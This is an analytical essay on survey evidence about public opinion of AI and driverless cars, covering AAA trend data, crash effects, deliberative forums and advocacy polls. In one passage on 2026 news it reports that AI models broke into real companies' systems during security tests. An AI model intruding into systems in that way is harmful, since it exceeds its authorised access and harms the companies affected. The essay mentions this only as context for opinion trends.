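Experience is least likely to raise acceptance of AI that makes decisions about people. Although 72% of Americans in the Rutgers survey had used an AI tool, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Using a chatbot gives people little reason to change their minds about such decisions, and being judged by an AI system may not either. Unlike a passenger in a driverless car, who knows whether she arrived safely, a rejected job applicant usually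 can't tell whether the system judged her fairly.

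## What accidents and scandals do to the numbers

Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car, so most get their ideas about the cars from other sources, including news of crashes. If crashes change opinion only briefly, a poll taken just after one is a poor guide to what people will think for the rest of the year.

The best-known evidence comes from AAA, which has surveyed US drivers about self-driving cars since 2016. It reports the shares who would be afraid to ride in one, would trust it or are unsure. In the first survey, three in four were afraid, according to Automotive Fleet.

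| AAA survey | Method | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Phone | 78% |
| December 2017 | Phone | 63% |
| April 2018 | Phone | 73% |
| January 2019 | Phone | 71% |
| January 2020 | Panel, mostly online | about 60% |
| 2022 | Panel, mostly online | 55% |
| January 2023 | Panel, mostly online | 68% |
| January 2024 | Panel, mostly online | 66% |
| January 2025 | Panel, mostly online | 61% |

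AAA's fact sheets describe the aim of each survey but don't quote the question. The aim in AAA (2017) was to find out whether drivers were "comfortable with the idea of riding in a self-driving car", and in AAA (2019) whether they "fear riding in a fully self-driving vehicle". If the question changed in the same way, the word "fear" or "fully" could have affected the answers.

### The change of method in 2020

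The table's figures for fear, 78% in 2017 and 61% in 2025, aren't comparable because AAA changed its survey method between those years. Until 2019, interviewers phoned randomly selected landline and mobile numbers. In 2020, AAA switched to a panel recruited by probability sampling, whose members mostly answer online. AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that its results "are not directly comparable to results from prior years".

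The switch coincided with a rise in the share of drivers who were unsure, from 4% in January 2017 and 7% in April 2018 to 28% in January 2020. Phone interviewers often record "unsure" only when a person volunteers it, while online forms usually list it as an answer. AAA doesn't say whether its answer options changed in this way, but the 21-point rise from 2018 to 2020 is close to the increase Smith found when pollsters offered an explicit "don't know".

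The next table excludes respondents who were unsure. It covers surveys for which at least two of the three shares are known, with the third calculated by subtraction where necessary.

| AAA survey | Afraid | Would trust | Unsure | Afraid, leaving out the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 78% | 19% | 4% | 80% |
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% | 7% | 78% |
| January 2020 | about 60% | 12% | 28% | 83% |
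| 2022 | 55% | 15% | about 30% | 79% |
| January 2024 | 66% | 9% | 25% | 88% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% | 82% |

Among drivers who took a position, 80% were afraid in 2017 and 82% in 2025, so the apparent 17-point fall in fear disappears. This correction is rough, because people who said they were unsure online might not have split like everyone else if an interviewer had pressed them. But the share who would trust the car also fell, from 19% to 13%, which is hard to explain if drivers had become less afraid.

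Comparisons are safer within each period. Among the phone surveys, the margin of error on a change is 5 or 6 points, so the fall during 2017 and the rise by April 2018 were both probably more than sampling error. Among the panel surveys, the 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023 is too large to be chance, but the 5-point fall between 2024 and 2025 could be. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports that the 2025 survey covered 888 drivers and had a margin of error of 4.4 points, which makes the margin on a change about 6 points.

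### The Uber and Tesla deaths of March 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Five days later, a Tesla driver in California died in a crash while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. AAA phoned 1,014 people from 5 to 8 April. Its *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) attributes the rise in fear, from 63% to 73%, to "high-profile crashes".

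The timing fits, but the conclusion depends heavily on the December survey. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that fear was 78% in January 2017, so drivers were no more afraid just after the two deaths than they had been 15 months earlier. People may have become less afraid during 2017 before the crashes reversed this, or something unusual about the December survey, such as the questions that came before, may have produced a low figure. A year later, AAA itself described feelings as "mostly unchanged" over the series, with nearly three in four Americans afraid.

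A different pollster's figures make it more likely that opinion really got worse. Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) compares two surveys of about 2,200 people each, one from mid-January and one that began 11 days after Herzberg's death.

| Self-driving cars are... | January 2018 | 29 March–1 April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than human drivers | 33% | 27% |
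| Less safe than human drivers | 36% | 50% |
| Neither of these answers | 31% | 23% |

The share who thought the cars were less safe rose by 14 points, with a margin of about 3. The share who thought they were safer fell by only 6 points, and the share who gave neither answer fell by the other 8. So the crashes may have given an opinion to some people who didn't have one, as well as changing minds.

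In the later survey, 60% of respondents had heard at least something about the Uber crash. If the news caused the whole rise and affected only these people, the share of them who thought the cars were less safe must have risen by about 23 points. The Tesla crash also happened between the two surveys, so Morning Consult can't separate the effects of the two crashes. The 40% who had heard about the Tesla crash presumably overlap a lot with the 60%.

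An earlier fatal crash had much less effect. On 30 June 2016, news broke that a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had died in May. About two weeks later, the consultancy AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans (Fortune, 2016). Interest in self-driving was about 3 points lower than in a similar survey six weeks earlier, while awareness of the technology was about 10 points higher. A 3-point fall could be due to chance even with two random samples of 1,500. The Boston Consulting Group likewise found no significant change in opinion over the year.

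The contrast between the two cases may come from who died. The man in the Tesla had chosen to use Autopilot, whereas Herzberg had no say in whether Uber tested its cars on her street. But the questions may explain the contrast just as well, because AlixPartners asked about interest and Morning Consult about safety, and people can find a technology interesting even after deciding it is dangerous.

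Reminding people of crashes during a survey doesn't necessarily change their answers. Ohio State University's *Nearly Half the Public Thinks Autonomous Vehicles Are Less Safe* quotes a Morning Consult poll from September 2021, which told respondents about a series of Tesla crashes and a government investigation. The share who trusted autonomous vehicles then rose by 1 point, within the margin of error. Many respondents may have heard the news before the survey, so their first answers may already have reflected it.

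### When the pollster changes too

Before-and-after comparisons are much weaker when the two polls come from different firms. Brookings' *survey finds only 21 percent willing to ride in a self-driving car* reports "a drop in favorability" because 20% of its respondents viewed the cars favourably, compared with 32% in Morning Consult's spring 2018 poll. But the unfavourable share was almost the same, at 59% for Brookings and 57% for Morning Consult. The main difference was that 21% gave neither answer to Brookings, compared with 11% for Morning Consult. That could happen without anyone changing their mind if Brookings had made it easier not to choose a side.

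Comparing Pew's surveys could mislead in the same way, even though they come from one organisation. Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident* reports that 56% of adults in May 2017 would not want to ride in a driverless car. Bishop reports that in February 2026, 71% were not too or not at all comfortable with riding in one. A person can be uncomfortable with something and still want to try it, so the 15-point difference doesn't measure how far opinion fell.

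### Comparing interviews just before and just after an event

Two polls taken three months apart can differ for many reasons besides a crash, even if they use the same question and method. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, discuss a stronger method, which uses surveys that are already under way when something unexpected happens. Suppose a pollster interviews people about driverless taxis from Monday to Sunday, and one of the taxis kills a cyclist on Wednesday night. She can compare the people she interviewed before the crash with those she interviewed afterwards. Everyone answers the same questionnaire within a few days, so slower changes in opinion have little time to affect the results.

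The event divides the sample roughly as a coin toss would, provided that four conditions hold:

- Nobody saw the event coming. If a city announces a ban weeks ahead, opinion may change before the ban starts.
- Nothing else that affects the answers happened at the same time. The Tesla death, five days after the Uber one, would have been a problem for a survey that continued into the following week.
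- The day of a person's interview has nothing to do with her opinion. Pollsters often reach retired people first and busy commuters last, and the two groups may differ about driverless taxis.
- People interviewed afterwards have heard the news. If only 60% have, the comparison understates the effect on those who did.

The crash can also affect who agrees to be interviewed. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a city supports driverless taxis and half opposes them, and that the crash makes supporters 20% less likely to answer a pollster. Of every 100 people who would have answered before the crash, 50 opponents and 40 supporters now do. Measured support falls from 50% to 44%, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting by age and sex might not correct this.

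The 2018 AAA and Morning Consult surveys can't be used in this way, because none of them was under way when Herzberg died. Pollsters that interview people every day are better placed. Morning Consult now tracks brands and industries through continuous surveys, according to *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026). If the company included questions about the safety of driverless cars, it could compare answers from the days before and after the next serious crash.

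### Social media posts

Social media also provides many posts from the days before and after a crash. Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, analysed 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crashes of March 2018. The share of tweets about self-driving technology that software classified as negative rose from 14% to 46%. The negative share of tweets about Uber rose from 19% to 30%.

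The 32-point rise is more than twice the 14-point change in Morning Consult's survey, but it doesn't mean that a third of the public turned against the cars. A tweet such as "Self-driving car kills woman in Arizona" reports a death, so software may well classify it as negative even if the person who posted it still supports the technology. A crash also changes who tweets about the cars, since many may be investors and enthusiasts beforehand and a much broader group joins in afterwards.

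*The autonomous vehicle social network* covers tweets posted before and after a Tesla Autopilot crash. The most frequent terms included "amazon" and "startup" before the crash, and "autopilot" and "vehicle" after it. Comparing the mood of the two sets of tweets therefore partly means comparing business news with accident news. To measure a change of opinion, researchers would have to follow the same accounts and separate reports of the crash from views about the technology.

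### How long the effects last

The YouTube comments analysed in *YouTube AV 50K* (2018) became more negative in March 2018 and more positive again within a few months. The researchers interpreted this as the public losing trust and regaining it. The recovery could also mean that people stopped discussing the crash and went back to discussing the cars.

AAA's figures don't show such a recovery. Fear was 73% three weeks after Herzberg's death and 71% nine months after that, a difference well within sampling error. If the crashes caused the rise from December's 63%, most of the effect lasted for the rest of the year. If the 63% was low by chance, there was little effect to fade. We can't tell which from the AAA series, because December's survey is the only one between January 2017 and the crashes.

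The next major scandal had no visible effect on the series. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the taxi dragged her several metres. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding part of the video. The share of AAA's respondents who were afraid was 68% nine months before these events and 66% three months after.

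A rise in October might have faded by January. Sampling error could also have hidden a lasting rise of up to about 4 points. The scandal may have affected San Francisco much more than the rest of the country. If GrowSF is right that the incidents of 2023 caused the scepticism there, the recovery in its polls by 2025 suggests that even a strong local reaction can fade within two years in a city where the taxis keep running.

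The largest rise in fear in AAA's panel surveys, from 55% to 68%, came before the Cruise accident. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* calls it a major increase. In 2024, AAA's engineering director spoke of "an increase in consumer fear over the past few years", according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024). That may describe the change better than a sudden reaction to any one event.

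Another series gives more support for a gradual decline. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports on surveys that put the same questions to about 2,000 members of a probability panel each summer. Respondents first watched a video explaining the levels of automation, and the analysis covers licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of it. Between 2019 and 2025, trust fell for cars that drive themselves, whether everywhere or only under some conditions, but rose for systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays in charge.

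The foundation suggests that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have shaped opinion, but it didn't ask drivers what news they had seen. Consistent with that suggestion, drivers became less comfortable with fully automated taxis, buses and private cars but more comfortable with fully automated trains, so they weren't simply losing faith in automation. They may also distinguish between trains and cars because trains run on tracks and can't swerve into pedestrians.

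The foundation also had answers from 316 drivers who took part in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Asked which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning, about 35% chose a lower level the second time, 23% chose a higher one and 41% gave the same answer. These drivers aren't necessarily representative, but their answers show that a slow overall trend can hide a lot of individual change.

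### The warnings and incidents of 2026

In 2026, opinion of AI in general seemed to hold steady through a much larger burst of bad news. Over the summer, AI models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, and public warnings about AI's dangers surged. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in late September.

Support for more regulation of AI seemed to rise. The progressive polling project Navigator found 60% in favor in December 2025 and 66% in October 2026.

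Both trends could be real. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, and an AI model that breaks into a company's network doesn't affect most people's day. An accountant who finds AI useful at work could read about the intrusions, still expect AI to do her more good than harm, and decide that somebody should supervise the companies that make it. "More regulation" is also relative to existing rules. Someone who was satisfied with those rules in December could want stricter ones by October because the models had become more capable, without thinking any worse of AI.

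In experiments, however, reading articles or short texts about AI's drawbacks changed people's beliefs about AI much more than their support for regulation. The 2026 trends show the opposite. A real break-in might affect policy views more than an article does, since it gives people something specific to regulate, but the contrast is a reason to look closely at the measurements.

The evidence that the two trends really diverged is weak, because the changes are small enough for sampling error to matter. Quinnipiac's figure fell by 2 points and Navigator's rose by 6, so the trends differ by 8 points. If each of the four polls had been a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error on that difference would be about 6 points. Weighting could easily widen it to 8, since it widened the margin of AAA's 2025 survey by a third.

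The dates don't match either. Navigator's first poll came three months before Quinnipiac's, so support for regulation could have risen between December and March, before the summer's events. In data that run to April 2026, Laughlin found that trust in AI was already declining even as use rose, and that AI ranked tenth for distrust among 198 categories that Morning Consult tracks. A further fall by autumn could be the same trend continuing.

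To find out whether the incidents raised demand for regulation without changing general opinion, a single pollster would have to ask the same people both questions before and after. If the polls were six months apart, the results would still combine the effects of the intrusions, the warnings, the autumn's election campaign and other events.

In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. USC Schaeffer (2026) had surveyed Los Angeles County between February and May, which gives a baseline for measuring the reaction there. But only 9% rated driverless cars as safe from accidents, so that share could not fall much, however strongly people reacted. A question about whether the taxis should be legal would leave more room to detect a change.

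Waymo's poll results also depend on which question is asked. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of the company worsened during the year, while the share who would consider using it grew. A reporter writing about the ban could cite the first trend as evidence that Waymo is in trouble, and the company could cite the second to argue otherwise.

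## What people do, vote for and decide after deliberation

Waymo's passenger numbers are more favorable to the company than polls on self-driving cars are. In 2025, 61% of US drivers told AAA that they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, but by November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune. An investor might conclude that the polls were wrong.

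The two figures mostly describe different people. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so even if every ride in a week carried a different adult, the passengers would make up only about 0.2% of the adult population. If the 5% of adults in Pew's survey who had ever ridden in a driverless car were all enthusiastic customers, AAA's result would still change little. Ridership could also double because the same people ride twice as often, while everyone else stays just as afraid.

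For some purposes, ridership is still better evidence than surveys. A company forecasting demand for driverless taxis in Phoenix should trust its bookings more than what people say they would do, because passengers have paid for a trip and got into the car. But bookings don't measure the views of people who don't ride, such as a cyclist who never wanted a taxi but hates sharing the street with driverless ones.

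### Using AI without trusting it

Ipsos reports that strong majorities use AI tools they don't always trust. This can be sensible. A landlord who expects a mistake or two might still ask a chatbot to draft a letter to a tenant, because she will read it before she sends it. Her use shows that the tool saves her time even after she has checked its work, but she might not let an AI agent write to her tenants unsupervised.

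Heavy users want that kind of protection too. In *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, published by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, 94% of people who used AI daily at work wanted a person to step in when it made an error. Few people would want an error left alone, so the 94% is not very surprising. Participants' preference for systems that ask before acting is more informative, because they held it even when asking made the systems slower.

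Some people also have little choice about using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their jobs required it. A call-centre worker whose employer installs an AI assistant will appear in the usage figures whether or not she wants to use it. Even someone who uses AI freely has agreed only to her own use of it, on the terms available. She hasn't agreed that a bank may use it to assess her mortgage application, or that its maker needs no supervision.

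Frequent use of AI does not seem to imply consent to the current rules. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all Americans. Even among people who said they love the technology, 57% wanted more.

Only 26% of frequent AI users were more anxious than hopeful about it, compared with 58% of people who use it rarely or never. So a company can reasonably expect its customers to be more positive about AI than other people, but support for regulation is only slightly lower among frequent users.

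### What happens to a large majority at the ballot box

Support for background checks on gun sales in the United States was higher in a national poll than in three state votes. In 2015, Pew found that 85% of Americans favoured checks for private gun sales and sales at gun shows. Washington State passed a measure requiring checks for most private sales in 2014, with 59% of the vote. In November 2016, Nevada passed a similar measure with just over 50%, and Maine rejected one, with 48% in favour.

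Support in the Maine vote was 37 points lower than in the national poll. The comparison is rough, because gun ownership varies by state and voters differ from the adult population, but 37 points is a lot for those differences to explain.

Part of the explanation is that Pew asked about a principle in one sentence, while voters had to accept or reject a law with all its details. In Maine, opponents argued that the law would burden hunters who lent each other guns. A hunter could sincerely tell a pollster that he supports background checks and then vote against a law that required him to take a friend to a gun dealer before lending him a rifle.

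A campaign also gives people reasons they wouldn't have thought of during a phone poll. In Zaller and Feldman's terms, it adds considerations against the measure and keeps existing ones fresh in voters' minds. Voters may hear them from a neighbour or a hunting club they trust. Anyone still unsure can vote no to keep things as they are, an advantage "no" doesn't usually have in a poll.

Support for regulating AI may also be lower in a vote than in polls. Quinnipiac found 86% support for requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, almost the same as Pew's figure for background checks. If support fell by as much as it did in the three gun votes, between 49% and 60% would vote for the standards. A campaigner therefore can't tell from a poll showing 86% support whether a ballot measure would pass comfortably or lose.

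The fall could well be smaller for AI. Millions of Americans own guns and many see gun rights as part of who they are, while few voters feel that way about an AI company's freedom from safety tests. But opinions on AI standards are newer than opinions on gun control, so a campaign might change more people's minds.

Local votes on data centres would be a poor substitute for a vote on AI rules. A town might reject a data centre because of its noise and electricity use, or accept one for the tax revenue, whatever its residents think of AI. A vote on whether to allow robotaxis would come much closer to what pollsters ask about autonomous AI, although the result would also depend on details such as where the cars could drive.

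### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Elections for office are even weaker evidence of what people think about a single policy, because voters choose between candidates who differ on many. Shortly before the November 2026 midterms, Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported a poll of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. In the poll, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could influence the elections. The poll result doesn't support this by itself, because someone can oppose superintelligence and still choose a candidate based on rent or abortion.

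Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. Navigator Research asked people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on.

| Issue | Chose it among their top five, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inflation and the cost of living | 61% |
| Jobs and the economy | 44% |
| Healthcare | 41% |
| AI | 21% |

Only 21% of people put AI in their top five issues, about as many as chose crime or taxes. Since 66% wanted more regulation of AI, at least 45% of the public wanted this but didn't put AI in their top five. That is at least two thirds of those who wanted more regulation. The true share is probably higher, since some who chose AI may want the government to help American companies develop it faster rather than regulate it more.

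A politician can therefore ignore a large majority without losing many votes. Suppose a poll of 100 voters finds that 66 want more regulation and 12 want less. If 3 of the 66 and 4 of the 12 would switch candidates over the issue (the 3 and 4 are invented figures), a politician who sides with the majority loses one more vote than she gains.

AI is quickly becoming more salient. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, then to 16% in September and 21% in October. Most of the increase came in the last two months, after the summer's break-ins by AI models and the surge in warnings about AI. An election campaign was also under way, so those events may not explain the whole rise.

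Over the same ten months, support for more regulation rose by only 6 points. The news may mainly have made people who already wanted regulation care more about it, rather than changing people's minds. If so, a poll that measures only support for regulation would miss most of what changed.

### Support after hearing both sides

A majority can hold even after people hear opposing arguments. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 1,202 adults by the Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, which recruited them from opt-in panels in July and August 2025. The survey took about 20 minutes and covered six proposals, such as requiring certain AI programs to pass tests before anyone could use them to decide on loans, jobs or medical coverage.

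Respondents first read a briefing on AI and the proposal. They then read five arguments for testing and five against, in turn, and rated how convincing each was. Finally, they rated the proposal from 0 to 10 and said whether they favoured or opposed it. 79% favoured it and 20% opposed it.

Most of them also found each argument against testing at least somewhat convincing (59% to 69%, compared with 77% to 84% for the arguments in favour). In the last pair of arguments, 77% were convinced that AI's biases called for testing and 69% that officials would insert their own biases, so at least 46% found both convincing. The difference between the two sides was larger for "very convincing" ratings, which no more than 25% gave to any argument against testing and 33% to 47% gave to each argument in favour.

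Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation, says that Americans are wary of regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI. The ratings are consistent with this, and they show less enthusiasm for the proposal than the final vote suggests. Only 70% rated the proposal above the midpoint of the scale, labelled "just tolerable", so at least 9% favoured it while finding it no better than tolerable.

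Horowitz had found that people became more supportive of autonomous weapons when he gave them reasons to use them. Respondents in the Maryland survey read that the weapons could be more accurate than humans and keep soldiers safer, and that countries outside a ban would gain an advantage, but they also read arguments for a ban. After reading both sides, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty against weapons that decide on their own to fire.

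This doesn't necessarily conflict with Horowitz's result, because a treaty would restrict other countries too. Someone could want the American army to have autonomous weapons if its enemies do, and still prefer that nobody has them.

The researchers didn't ask respondents whether they favoured the proposals before showing them the arguments. The survey therefore shows that large majorities supported the proposals afterwards, but not whether the arguments raised or lowered support. The researchers could have measured that effect by asking a randomly chosen half of the sample the final question without any arguments.

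Critics can also object that the briefing material favoured the proposal. Before respondents reached any argument, it compared AI testing with the tests the government requires for new drugs, which makes the proposal sound familiar and reasonable. The arguments in favour described actual harm, such as a fraud-detection program that wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom lost their homes. The arguments against were mostly general points about innovation and bureaucracy.

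The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that experts from each side reviewed the material to ensure that the briefings were balanced and the arguments were the strongest available. This review is a substantial safeguard, but it can't make the two cases equally vivid. People who have lost their homes are easy to describe, but nobody can identify a patient who would have been cured by a product that regulation prevented.

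### Opinion before and after a weekend of discussion

A deliberative poll surveys a sample of the public, gives its members balanced material and time to discuss it, and surveys them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s to find out what people would think if they could consider an issue properly.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held the best-documented deliberative forum on AI, about how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Over a weekend, they discussed proposals in small groups by video, using material that listed pros and cons, and questioned panels of experts. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same two surveys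 but didn't take part in the discussions.

Participants in all four countries thought better of AI afterwards.

| Country | AI has a positive impact, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

The discussions may not be the only reason opinions of AI improved. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys, so some people may have come to like AI by trying it.

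For each specific proposal, Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's change in support, on a scale from 0 to 10, from the participants' change and attributed the difference to the forum. By this measure, support for letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them fell by 0.6 in the United States and 1.1 in Brazil. In Spain, support rose by 1.0 for letting chatbots use past conversations if they tell users and let them delete their history.

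After deliberation, participants favoured some restrictions more and others less. Germans became less keen on limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, for example, while Spaniards became keener on restricting task-specific chatbots to their task. Americans changed least, with statistically significant shifts on only 4 of 36 proposals, when about 2 would be expected by chance.

Stanford reasonably points out that opinions that survive a weekend of counterarguments are also a result. This suggests that ordinary polls of Americans on these questions were not far from what informed Americans would say. American participants became more positive about AI but also more opposed to chatbots secretly using their conversations, so liking AI more doesn't make people want fewer limits on it.

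### The forum on AI agents

A later forum, described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, dealt directly with AI agents. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India met online for small-group discussions and sessions with experts. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project.

Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Neither the lab's summary nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives figures for this change, so "open" could mean anything from a sizeable minority to a large majority.

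Meta describes participants in the forum as more open to "agent autonomy" with controls such as final approval, but final approval removes much of the autonomy. The forum is evidence that people may accept an agent that finds a flight and waits for permission to buy it. It doesn't show that they would accept one that buys the ticket and then sends a receipt.

Participants in an earlier forum in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey similarly supported agents that remember past conversations, especially when users could see and control what was happening, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

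### Objections to deliberative polls

Company backing is a reason for suspicion. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta was the first private company to initiate a deliberative poll to collect opinions relevant to its products, although Stanford ran it. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. The guiding questions for the 2025 forum were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. They did not cover whether companies should release agents yet.

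Stanford's main protection against biased briefing material is outside review. The reviewers for the 2025 forum included academics, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project. But according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the Collective Intelligence Project also advised the group of companies, so it wasn't a complete outsider. Meta has also promised to disclose more about how it uses the results and is supporting independent researchers who will evaluate the data. These measures make bias in the briefing easier to detect, but they don't give the public control over what the forum discusses.

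The people who attend these forums are also unusual. For the 2023 forum, YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels. A third expressed interest and 9% took part. Only 39% of those invited attended, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. Participants may therefore have been more curious or more open to persuasion than Chang and colleagues' control group.

Chang and colleagues reply that the groups held similar views beforehand. That was true in Brazil, Spain and the United States, but in Germany the groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals, though mostly by less than one point out of ten. Even where the groups started with similar views, people who stayed at home might have reacted differently to the arguments.

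Some of the samples are very small. For Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about things like jobs and housing. Even if the 52 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. If 60% of them supported a proposal, support among all Coloradans could still be below half.

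Deliberating also did not give participants a vote on the law. Seven months later, the state's legislature weakened and delayed it, as The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports. Companies would have to tell people that they were using AI to make such decisions, but would no longer have to explain how the AI contributed to them.

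The most fundamental objection to deliberative polls, made in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), is that they report a hypothetical public will rather than the actual one. Most people will never spend a weekend questioning experts about AI agents. They will vote after hearing slogans, party leaders and their friends, as they did in the gun votes, so a deliberative poll may be a poor forecast of an election.

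Fishkin answers that the result is meant to be hypothetical, because it shows a government what people would want if they knew more. *DeliberationBench* cites research showing that participants learn from the process, and that on complex policies it can bring opposing parties closer together. Fishkin's argument is good for subjects such as legal liability for AI agents, on which most people have no opinion for an ordinary poll to measure. It is weaker for driverless taxis, because residents who have never read a briefing may already know whether they want the cars on their street.

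## Polls used to claim a public mandate

Politicians, companies and campaigners who claim to know what the public wants usually cite ordinary surveys, some of which they commissioned, rather than deliberative polls. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) ends by claiming a "clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders". Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) claims a "clear mandate for responsibility and collaboration". The institute used its survey to argue for strong regulation, and Google used its own to argue that the public supports AI innovation.

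### The Future of Life Institute's survey

In the autumn of 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the definitions that respondents read. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled humans on a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" meant systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks.

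Respondents rated several approaches to developing advanced AI on a scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". The institute reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe.

People could support as many approaches as they liked. The two shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% supported both, perhaps because they wanted a pause now and slow development later. Regulating AI like software was at least as popular as the pause, which is harder to explain. At least 28% must have supported both this and the pause, although companies release most software without asking a regulator.

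Some respondents probably agreed with whatever sounded reasonable. Among people who knew least about what AI can do, 39% supported unrestricted development. But when Bryson Gillette asked respondents to choose one position on expert-level AI, only 21% of this group wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

The single-position question is therefore better evidence of what people want. On expert-level AI, 17% of all respondents said nobody should ever develop it, and 40% would wait for proof that it is safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, the figures were 30% and about 34%.

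The institute also says that only 5% support the status quo, which it describes as fast, unregulated development. That figure leaves out people who were content with normal business processes, arguably a better description of what AI companies do now. Including them raises support to 17% for expert-level AI and 16% for superhuman AI, which is still a small minority but about three times the institute's headline figure.

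The survey was fairly balanced in one respect, since respondents rated reasons to develop AI as well as reasons not to. 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 60% said the same about competing with other countries. But they didn't have to weigh these benefits against a pause. The 64% figure also doesn't show who respondents thought should decide when AI is safe, or whether they would still want a pause if China kept developing AI.

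The institute claims a mandate for something milder than a pause. It tells policymakers and companies to "advance cautiously and responsibly", educate people and involve scientific institutions, which nearly all AI companies would say they already do.

### Google's survey

Ipsos questioned about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google between 22 September and 10 October 2025. The annotated questionnaire, Ipsos (2026), shows that respondents had to say which of two goals was "more important, even if neither is exactly right":

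- "Protecting industries that may be impacted by AI through AI regulation" (41%)
- "Fostering advancements in science, medicine, and other fields through AI innovation" (58%)

Google says in its summary of the result that 41% "favor regulation". Stanford HAI titled its chart of the same answers "AI innovation vs. AI regulation", although the chart's key mentions protecting industries.

Both labels are misleading, because the question presents regulation only as a way to protect industries. It doesn't mention protecting people from fraud, unsafe cars or AI that escapes human control. A cancer patient might want AI to find new drugs and also want a regulator to test any AI that diagnoses patients. She would probably choose science and medicine, and Google would then leave her out of the 41% who "favor regulation". The question also has no answer for people who think both goals are equally important.

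The results by country suggest that the question doesn't measure caution about AI very well. In India, where 69% were more excited than concerned about AI, 54% chose protecting industries, the highest share of any country. In Japan, where 44% were more excited than concerned, 67% chose innovation. Across all 21 countries, the correlation between excitement and choosing innovation is only about 0.25.

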